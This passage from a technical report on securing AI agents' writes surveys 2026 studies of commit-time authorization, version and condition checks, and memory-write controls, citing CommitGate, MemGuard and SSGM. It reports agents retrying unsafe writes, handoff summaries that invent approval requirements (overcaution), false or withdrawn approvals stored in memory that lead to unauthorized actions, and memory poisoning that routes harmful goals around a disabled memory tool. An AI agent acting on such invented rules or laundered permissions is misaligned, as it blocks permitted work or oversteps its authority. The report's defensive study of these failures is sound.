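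The full sequence of check, reservation and write took 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is short compared with the time a model spends reasoning. On average, CommitGate added less than one millisecond compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy. That difference reflects only the time added by CommitGate's general design, since the simpler program also had to check approvals.

The authorization check can also be added to systems that hold writes until a task is complete. In a small test with Atomix, all ten publications met Atomix's conditions for release, but six had lost their approval. Adding the check stopped those six and let the other four through.

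### What the proofs establish

Santos-Grueiro also proved several properties of commit-time authorization in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proofs show that every write the sink commits has one complete justification at the moment of commit, whatever sequence of withdrawals, version changes and cancellations occurs. They also show that a reservation works only once and only for the write it specifies.

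The proofs depend on four main assumptions.

| Assumption | How the refund could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Mediation: every protected write goes through the sink | The agent finds a payment key and pays the refund directly |
| Atomic checking | The supervisor withdraws the approval between the check and the payment |
| Honest issuers, which never reuse an identifier | The approval service attaches an old approval to the new version of the order |
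| A complete policy | Nobody included replacements in the policy, so the refund passes |

Lean also checked counterexamples showing that the guarantee fails without these assumptions. The proofs are therefore most useful for identifying what a developer still has to establish about the real system. Mediation is the hardest of these assumptions to establish, for the reasons the PocketOS deletion showed.

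The proofs concern a mathematical model, and nobody has proved that the Python software matches it. The proofs don't cover crash recovery. Santos-Grueiro also notes that neither prototype with separate approval and resource services satisfies the honest-issuer assumption, so the results that rely on that assumption don't apply to either one.

### Version checks that refuse safe writes

A strict check can also refuse writes that should be allowed. In one of Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, each approval applied to one version of a whole ticket. When someone changed a field the agent had never read, the version went up and the software refused the agent's write. In another case, all five models requested two approved writes in one message. The first write raised the version, which invalidated the approval for the second.

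Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often this happens with different checks. Suppose the shop stores the approval in the order's own record, and a separate program pays any refund marked as due. The executor could make the write depend on the version:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET refund = 'due'
WHERE id = 1042 AND version = 7;
```

Or it could name the conditions that matter:

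```sql
UPDATE orders SET refund = 'due'
WHERE id = 1042 AND refund = 'none'
  AND approval = 'live' AND replacement = 'none';
```

Both statements check and write in one atomic step, and both block the refund if the supervisor withdraws the approval. If a colleague corrects the customer's phone number, the version rises to 8, so the first statement blocks a valid refund while the second allows it. The second statement would also have caught the original mistake with order 1042.

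Zheng and colleagues tested 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role, on a PostgreSQL database. A second program changed the data at the worst possible moment. Some changes made the pending write unsafe and others were harmless. Each method faced 3,520 trials, of which 1,600 involved a harmless change.

| Method | Unsafe writes, all trials | Writes blocked after a harmless change | Safe completions, all trials | Median time |
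|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Refuse if anything in the system changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Refuse if the record's version changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Refuse if a relevant condition is false | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Lock the record, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

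A safe completion is a trial that ended in the right state, even if the other program did the work. Locking scored highest because it made the other program wait until the agent's write finished. Locking works for the final check, but a shop can't keep an order locked during a long wait for a supervisor's approval.

The mix of harmful and harmless changes was fixed in advance, so the percentages don't predict how often either occurs in practice. Checking and then writing as separate steps did as badly as not checking at all, because the test always placed the change between the check and the write. When changes came at random times, the same method allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. Rechecking just before a write is therefore much safer than not checking, but an atomic condition is equally fast and doesn't allow a change between the check and the write.

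Version checks performed worse as harmless changes became more common. In the busiest test, with 70% of the changes harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the condition check and 33.5% with the version check.

A version check is unreliable if it uses the number in the model's proposal, because the model can copy that number incorrectly. If the order moves from version 7 to 8 and the model wrote 8 by mistake, the check passes even though the agent never saw the new record. Relying on the model's number let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions across three small models, and in 14.7% for Phi-4-mini, which often wrote the wrong number. When the software kept its own record of the version the agent had read, no unsafe writes got through. In the refund proposal described earlier, the executor should therefore fill in `order_version` itself.

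### Different responses to different changes

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four responses to a write, rather than just allowing or refusing it. Its example is an £80 refund for a faulty item, handled by an agent that may refund up to £100.

| Change while the agent waits | Response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Refresh the name and continue |
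| The refund limit falls to £90 | Continue |
| Someone corrects the record to show that the item wasn't faulty | Ask the agent to make a new plan |
| The refund limit falls to £50 | Block the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block the refund |

The ATR prototype records which facts each decision depended on. When a fact changes, it rechecks only the conditions that relied on that fact. In 210,000 runs, ATR gave the intended response every time, whereas a version check sent the agent back to replan after all 84,000 harmless changes. The runs repeat only 15 cases, and the same rules defined both the checks and the right answers, so the perfect score shows only that the code works as designed.

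The record of dependencies has to be complete. When Lyu and colleagues randomly removed the only link between a critical fact and the pending action in 5% of cases, ATR wrongly allowed 5.05% of the unsafe actions, because each missing link let its unsafe action through. Some facts also lie outside the database that makes the write. In another test, the refund policy changed after the check while the order stayed the same. A final check of the order alone allowed the refund in all 100 repetitions, while a check of both the order and the policy refused it every time.

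### Changes that the conditions don't mention

A condition check doesn't catch changes that its author didn't anticipate. Zheng and colleagues tested five such changes, including an approval that had expired and a file that another job had just started using. The condition check allowed the unsafe write in all five cases. The version check stopped three, because those changes happened to raise the record's version. It missed the other two, which involved separate tables.

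The best argument for version checks is that they catch some problems nobody listed, although they also refuse too many writes. They are a sensible default for refunds, which are rare and hard to reverse, because a needless refusal just means the agent has to look at the order again. Checking specific conditions is better for records that change constantly, where a version check might block most of the agent's work. A developer can also use a version number that covers only the fields the supervisor saw. This avoids refusals over unrelated changes, such as a new phone number, without requiring a list of every possible danger.

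Adding a missing condition isn't always enough. In the case of the file that another job had started using, Zheng and colleagues made the deletion statement check for such jobs. This worked if the job had finished registering its use before the deletion began. If the registration and deletion overlapped, the database could check an older view of the data and delete the file anyway, which happened in all 100 trials. The deletion was safe only when both programs had to lock the file's record first, which raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

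Agents may also keep trying after a refusal. The four small models in the test retried the unsafe write after 48.2% of refusals when they were told only that the version had changed and then read a possibly outdated copy of the data. With current data, the rate was 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when they were also told that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when they were told which condition. The database would refuse these retries too, but a specific message such as "the supervisor withdrew approval at 14:02" makes the agent less likely to repeat a request that can't succeed.

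## Studies of unintended writes to an agent's own memory

An agent's memory is also a sink, because the agent may read a saved note weeks later and act on it, even though saving the note moves no money and alerts nobody. Software often extracts, merges and rewrites text automatically, without anyone deciding to save a particular claim. In experiments from 2026, this process recorded guesses as rules and withdrawn approvals as still in force. Checking notes before they enter memory reduces such errors, but it is safer still if the agent cannot treat any note as permission to act.

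### Temporary context and lasting storage

An agent's context is the text its model reads during one task, including the conversation, the tool results and its own reasoning. A wrong guess in the context normally disappears when the task ends, but stored memory remains, and software puts parts of it into the context of later tasks.

A compaction summary falls between the two. It usually lasts only until the task ends, but the agent continues from it without the original conversation. Compaction can drop a user's rules, as happened in the inbox experiment, or add rules that nobody gave.

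Memory can change in four main ways without anyone asking for a particular note:

- Software searches a conversation for "facts" and stores them as short sentences.
- The agent writes a summary for itself, and later steps treat it as a record.
- Software merges new information into an old note and overwrites the old wording.
- The agent saves an account of how it completed a task and reuses it as a method.

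Merging can gradually distort a note. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One rewrite changes this to "likes spicy food", a later one changes it to "loves very spicy food", and the agent then suggests ghost pepper wings.

Methods that an agent saves to memory can fail when circumstances change. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that learns to edit the first row after filtering a table, and so will edit the wrong record when a later table has a different order. In *MemEvoBench*'s tests (2026), agents whose memories recorded only the times a risky behaviour succeeded tended to underestimate the risk.

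Ordinary requests can also become permanent defaults. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes how an agent can overgeneralise a request that applied to one situation and later ask for confirmation less often. For example, after a user writes "just send it" about a dinner invitation, the agent might stop asking before it sends anything.

### Two current memory systems

Claude Code's auto memory and Google Cloud's Memory Bank differ in who starts a write and how easily someone can reverse it.

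| | Claude Code auto memory | Memory Bank |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a write | Claude decides during a session that something is worth keeping, or the user asks | The developer's software requests it, or a trigger fires |
| Changes to old notes | Claude can edit, merge or delete them | The service can update or delete them when new information arrives |
| Review | The user can open the notes as plain text files | The developer can list every version of a memory |
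| Undo | The user edits or deletes the file | The developer rolls the memory back to an earlier version |

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's auto memory is on by default in local sessions. Claude saves corrections, preferences, project decisions and pointers to outside information, and the interface shows messages such as "Saved 2 memories". Users can turn it off for all projects or just one. The documentation doesn't describe a version history, so users may need their own copy to restore an overwritten note. Claude Code also deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, so the transcript needed to check a note can be gone.

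Developers can set Memory Bank to generate memories after a number of events, after a period of inactivity or at fixed intervals, according to Google Cloud's *Ingest events*. The service then extracts information and adds, updates or removes memories (*Generate memories*). With a trigger of ten events, the tenth event starts a write even if nothing in the conversation is worth saving.

Its version history is much better. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, the service by default saves an unchangeable copy each time a memory changes. For automatic changes, the copy includes what the service extracted before merging, so a developer can see whether the extraction or the merge caused an error. Developers can attach a label naming the source. Copies expire after 365 days unless the developer chooses another period, but they last only 48 hours after the memory is deleted.

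In both systems, people normally review a note after the agent can already use it. A developer can prevent writes in advance with Memory Bank's access conditions. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* describes these as limits on who may read or write particular sets of memories. An agent whose account has read-only access to a set can't change the memories in it, whatever the model outputs.

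### Guesses that become rules in a handoff summary

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) tested what agents add to the summaries they write for themselves. The tasks involved updating customer records, publishing reports and changing code in a simulated environment. Each task had a ledger listing which actions the agent could take freely, which needed approval and which were forbidden, so Chu could compare every summary with the real permissions.

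The agent worked until a fixed step, or until it tried to finish, and then wrote a handoff summary. The software discarded the history and started a successor, normally the same model, with only the system prompt and the summary. The main tests used the small open models Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b.

A guess typically became a rule in four steps:

1. The system prompt included the sentence "Some actions need approval."
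2. The agent reasoned, "Before publishing, I might need approval", although the ledger allowed it to publish freely.
3. The summary listed a request for approval as the next step.
4. The successor read this as part of its instructions and asked for approval.

In one case, the successor asked for approval in all four runs with the original summary, but in only one of four when Chu replaced the sentence about approval with neutral filler. In 46 of 64 such cases traced later, the agent had already linked the action to approval in its earlier reasoning, but as a guess that the summary made look settled.

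Chu then replaced the sentence in the system prompt with "Only actions that the rules or the user's request say need approval require it." On 60 task templates held out from development, the share of readable summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. On the development tasks, it fell from 5.0% to 1.8%. Agents in the held-out test asked for needed approvals about as often as before, in 2,199 of 3,840 episodes compared with 2,205.

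This fix is easy for a business that has written down all its rules. If some requirements are unwritten, the new sentence is false, and an agent that believes it may skip a necessary request. Chu didn't test that case. The percentages also depend on two AI readers, which examined only summaries that a simple program had flagged, so the counts probably leave out some unsupported restrictions.

The effect of the invented rules on later behaviour is less certain. On the development tasks, replacing them with filler reduced the number of runs in which the successor asked for confirmation from 251 to 151 of 256. In the main held-out test, the number fell only from 126 to 119 of 148, which could easily be chance. Many of the rules in that test came from a different mistake. The agent had asked to publish to the wrong place, the system had refused, and the summary recorded the refusal as a need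 for approval. Removing the invented rule still left the successor without the right destination. Stating the true permission, including the destination, reduced the number to 43.

### False approvals and hearsay

An invented restriction in an agent's memory makes the agent too cautious, which wastes people's time and adds to the routine prompts they approve without much thought. The agent can also become reckless if its memory contains an approval that nobody gave.

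In one of Chu's tasks, a colleague approved renaming a folder, then withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary recorded that the approval would be valid once a maintenance window opened. The successor agent renamed the folder in two of four runs, but in none of the runs where filler replaced that claim. Across two sets of replays, removing false approvals reduced the number of runs with unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 of 120. No unauthorized actions occurred when the agent had the full history instead of a summary. In a later set, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs.

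These false approvals were rare, appearing in 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's in one held-out set. But a single one can cause an irreversible write, so teams should worry about them more than about invented restrictions, which were more common.

In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) found that every model they used to write long-term memories created false permissions in procurement, finance and cybersecurity tasks. When they gave the same stored memories to two different acting models, the models' rates of unauthorized action differed by at most 0.9 percentage points in each area. Replacing the agent that reads a false permission therefore helps very little.

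Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that memory products rewrite casual, hedged remarks as flat statements, which agents then act on. Kwon tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations, with an agent that granted or refused access to a computer system. Early in a session, someone mentioned that Alice was an administrator, a status she later lost.

Kwon then sent the agent 16 access requests for each product. When the change came up in the session, both products updated the memory and the agent wrongly granted no requests. When the change happened elsewhere, the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. No attacker was involved, and the original remark had been true.

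Marking a false memory as unverified made agents less likely to act on it but didn't stop them. In a test with a planted false claim, agents granted 72% of requests without the mark and 28% to 52% with it, depending on the model. Telling agents to distrust the memory stopped wrong grants, but the agents then passed every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. When they could also consult a reliable staff directory, all three models tested made every decision correctly.

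Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, labeled each claim with how much authority its source had. In one complete system, model-assigned labels eliminated the authorization errors the researchers had observed, without reducing success on permitted tasks. Such a label probably helps more than "unverified" because it concerns what the claim may be used for. It can't restore information that the memory writer left out, such as the withdrawal of an approval.

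### The note that the customer always gets refunds

Suppose the shop lets the customer keep the mistaken $80 refund on order 1042, even though the replacement also arrives. Memory software extracts "customer always gets refunds" from the conversation as a fact. A month later, the same customer writes that order 1108, worth $60, is two days late.

| Stage | No gate | Gate before storage |
|---|---|---|
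| After the first conversation | The software saves "customer always gets refunds" | The gate rejects that sentence and saves "refund of $80 on order 1042", with a link to the payment record |
| The $60 order is late | The agent reads the note and proposes a refund without checking the parcel | The agent sees one past refund and looks up the parcel |
| The executor checks the proposal | The amount is within the limits, so it pays | It receives no proposal, because the parcel is still moving |
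| After the second conversation | The software finds another refund, which seems to confirm the note | Memory still contains one refund |

Without a gate, each refund becomes evidence for the note that caused it. The executor doesn't break this loop, because the second proposal violates none of its rules.

The gate can be ordinary code if the memory has a fixed format. The shop could allow contact preferences and records of past events, such as a refund with an order number and an amount, and check the events against the payment records. If there is no record type for permissions or refund policy, the extracted sentence can't be stored. A free-text field would remove this protection, since the model could write the same sentence there.

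When deciding whether a refund is allowed, the executor should ignore memory and read the policy and the order from their own databases. The note could still lead the agent to make a bad proposal, but the executor could never pay a refund because of it. This protection works even if the gate misses a bad sentence.

### Ways to control memory writes

There are six main controls, and a developer can combine them.

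| Control | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only memory during a task | The agent's account can read notes but not save them | Bad notes from earlier; a later process that saves them automatically |
| Held candidates | New notes wait in a separate store that the agent doesn't read | Careless reviewers |
| Validation gate | Code or a model checks each note before storage | Whatever the check doesn't cover |
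| Source labels | Each note records who supplied the claim and when | A true source that was mistaken |
| Append-only log | The original events stay unchanged behind the working copy | Events that the log never recorded |
| Rollback | The software restores an earlier version of a note | Actions the agent has already taken because of it |

Read-only memory and held candidates are the simplest to enforce. They prevent a guess from one task from influencing the next if the agent has nowhere else to leave notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and disabled their memory tool. Some agents passed the goals on to later agents through shared files. Similarly, a coding agent with auto memory switched off can leave a note in a project file that it will read next time.

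Lam and colleagues combine several of these controls in the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework (SSGM), which they published in March 2026. It is a design proposal with no experiments. It puts a separate layer between the agent and its memory:

1. The agent proposes a change to memory.
2. A write gate compares the change with a protected set of core facts and rejects it if the two contradict each other.
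3. Accepted changes go into a working copy that the agent can search.
4. An append-only log keeps the original observations.
5. From time to time, the software compares the working copy with the log and corrects what has drifted.
6. When the agent searches memory, a read gate removes notes that are too old, lack a trusted source or belong to someone else.

The write gate accepts any false statement that the core facts don't contradict. For example, it can reject "customer always gets refunds" if the core facts include "the shop refunds only lost or faulty items", but it accepts the sentence if they include only the customer's name and address.

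The log is more promising because it lets the software return to the original words. Lam and colleagues argue that if each rewrite adds at most ε of error, T rewrites can add up to Tε. Correcting the memory against the log after every N rewrites limits the accumulated error to about Nε, plus any error the correction leaves behind. With 1,000 rewrites and a correction every 20, the bound falls from 1,000ε to about 20ε, plus that remaining error. But the argument assumes that the correction works reliably, which is hard to ensure if a language model performs it.

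The age filter has a subtler fault. SSGM gives each memory a freshness score,

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ),

where t is the time since the agent last used the memory successfully, η sets how quickly the score falls and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η = 30 days and κ = 1, a note that nobody has used for 60 days scores 0.14. A note that the agent uses every week never falls below 0.79. The refund note would therefore stay fresh because the agent kept acting on it. Measuring age from the last time someone confirmed the claim would avoid this.

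### MemGuard and the fear of losing useful lessons

A strict gate on memory writes may stop an agent from learning. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their gate could reject a customer's new address because it conflicts with the old one. An agent that saves nothing also has to rediscover the same workaround in every task.

*MemGuard*, from August 2026, provides the best evidence on this objection. Its gate lets agents learn from past tasks but filters the lessons. After each task, a verifier model scores the attempt from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether it completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the steps were valid, and whether the lesson applies elsewhere. The software rescales each score to between 0 and 1 and averages them. If the result is uncertain, the verifier examines the attempt twice more, once focusing on evidence and once on risk.

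A lesson becomes active only if its average score is at least 0.70 and a separate confidence measure is at least 0.60. Otherwise, the software rejects it, keeps it as provisional or turns it into a warning. The failed edit of a table's first row might become a warning to check the row's identifier. The scores stay with each lesson and affect later searches, merges and deletions.

Wang and colleagues tested MemGuard with four models on four benchmarks of command-line work, programming and web tasks. It had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen-3.5-Plus, in percent. ReasoningBank is an earlier system that also saves lessons from successes and failures.

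| Memory | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Bench Verified | WebArena | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 42.3 |
| ReasoningBank | 64.6 | 80.1 | 50.5 | 46.2 |
| Verifier used once, at storage | 64.8 | 81.9 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| MemGuard without its entry check | 64.4 | 80.9 | 52.8 | 48.0 |
| Full MemGuard | 67.4 | 83.6 | 58.4 | 51.8 |

In these tests, removing the entry check that filters lessons lowered the agent's success rate by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, presumably because bad lessons misled the agent more often than the check discarded good ones. In a longer run of 2,294 programming issues, MemGuard's lead over ReasoningBank grew in the later stages. The checks and upkeep added 5 to 15 seconds per task compared with using no memory.

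The benchmarks suit this kind of gate because a failed test or an error message often shows that an attempt went wrong. A shop gets no such signal when it pays an unnecessary refund, since the customer is happy and the task looks complete. MemGuard also measures success at tasks, not whether a note grants false authority. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol measured this, and their safeguards involved a trade-off between preventing unauthorized actions and allowing legitimate ones. The objection therefore has some merit for notes about permission, but an agent can look permissions up in a database instead of learning them from experience.

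### A language model as the gate

MemGuard's verifier is a language model, so its judgment can be wrong. When Wang and colleagues checked 800 decisions by hand, they agreed with 86% of the verdicts from one verifier and 83% from another. In a larger comparison of 51,896 decisions with the benchmarks' own results, the verifier had a false-positive rate of 9.3%, meaning it passed that share of failed attempts as successes.

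Later checks catch some of these errors. The researchers traced 60 wrongly accepted attempts, and MemGuard kept 38 of them from becoming active memories. The other 22 became active. If the same proportion applied to the 93 wrongly accepted attempts per 1,000 failures, about 34 bad lessons would become active.

Averaging can hide a serious fault. Suppose the verifier gives the refund conversation full marks for completion, evidence and validity, but the lowest mark for whether the lesson applies elsewhere. The average is

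(1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75,

which is above the 0.70 threshold. MemGuard treats such disagreement between criteria as a sign of uncertainty, so it might examine the conversation again, and the confidence check might also stop the lesson. A rule that any lesson with the lowest mark must wait for review would be safer than relying on the average.

Random errors are also easier to tolerate than deliberate ones. In memory poisoning, an attacker places misleading content where an agent will read it, such as a web page or a document, hoping that the agent will save it and act on it later. Lin and colleagues point out that the agent may save the content in one conversation and act on it in another, when the original may be gone, so a check on either conversation alone can miss the connection. When Wang and colleagues randomly altered the verifier's verdicts, MemGuard tolerated the errors better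 than a filter applied only once. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee protection against an attacker who can consistently mislead the verifier.

A model-based gate therefore fails the worst-output test. It is useful for judging whether a programming tip is worth keeping, because a wrong answer there usually just wastes some time. Notes that could lead to a payment or a deletion need to be checked by ordinary code, or by a person who sees the original conversation next to the proposed note.

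### Rollback and what the surveys found missing

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, coded 435 works on agents with lasting state, according to which operations each one covered.

| Operation | Works |
|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 |
| Writing it | 200 |
| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 |
| Validating it | 87 |
| Forgetting it | 66 |
| Rolling back decisions it affected | 27 |

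Only 27 works, or about 6%, exposed any rollback mechanism, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after memory errors or what resources it required. The collection isn't exhaustive, but Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and related controls, so they are more likely to have overstated the share of such work than to have missed a large body of it.

The 27 also include three different abilities: restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an effect in the outside world. Memory Bank's rollback can only restore stored facts. If the shop restores the refund note to an earlier version, the customer still has the $60 the shop paid for order 1108.

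Other notes may also depend on the bad one. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that built new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. Cleaning up after a bad note therefore requires a record of which notes each later note and action relied on.

That record is more useful when each memory is written from a small part of the conversation. LinEra, another system in the survey by Lin and colleagues, deletes every memory whose writer had access to a deleted part of a conversation. When the writer summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation erased 73.0% of the memories, and the agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the writer worked on four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of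 the memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

Lin and colleagues list five requirements for governing memory. The system must authorise each write, record where each entry came from, show entries only to those allowed to see them, be able to restore an earlier state, and verify that deleted information is gone. The last two can conflict. If a customer asks a shop in April to delete an old address, restoring the March version of the memory must not bring the address back. The software therefore has to apply later deletions and withdrawn permissions to any version it restores.
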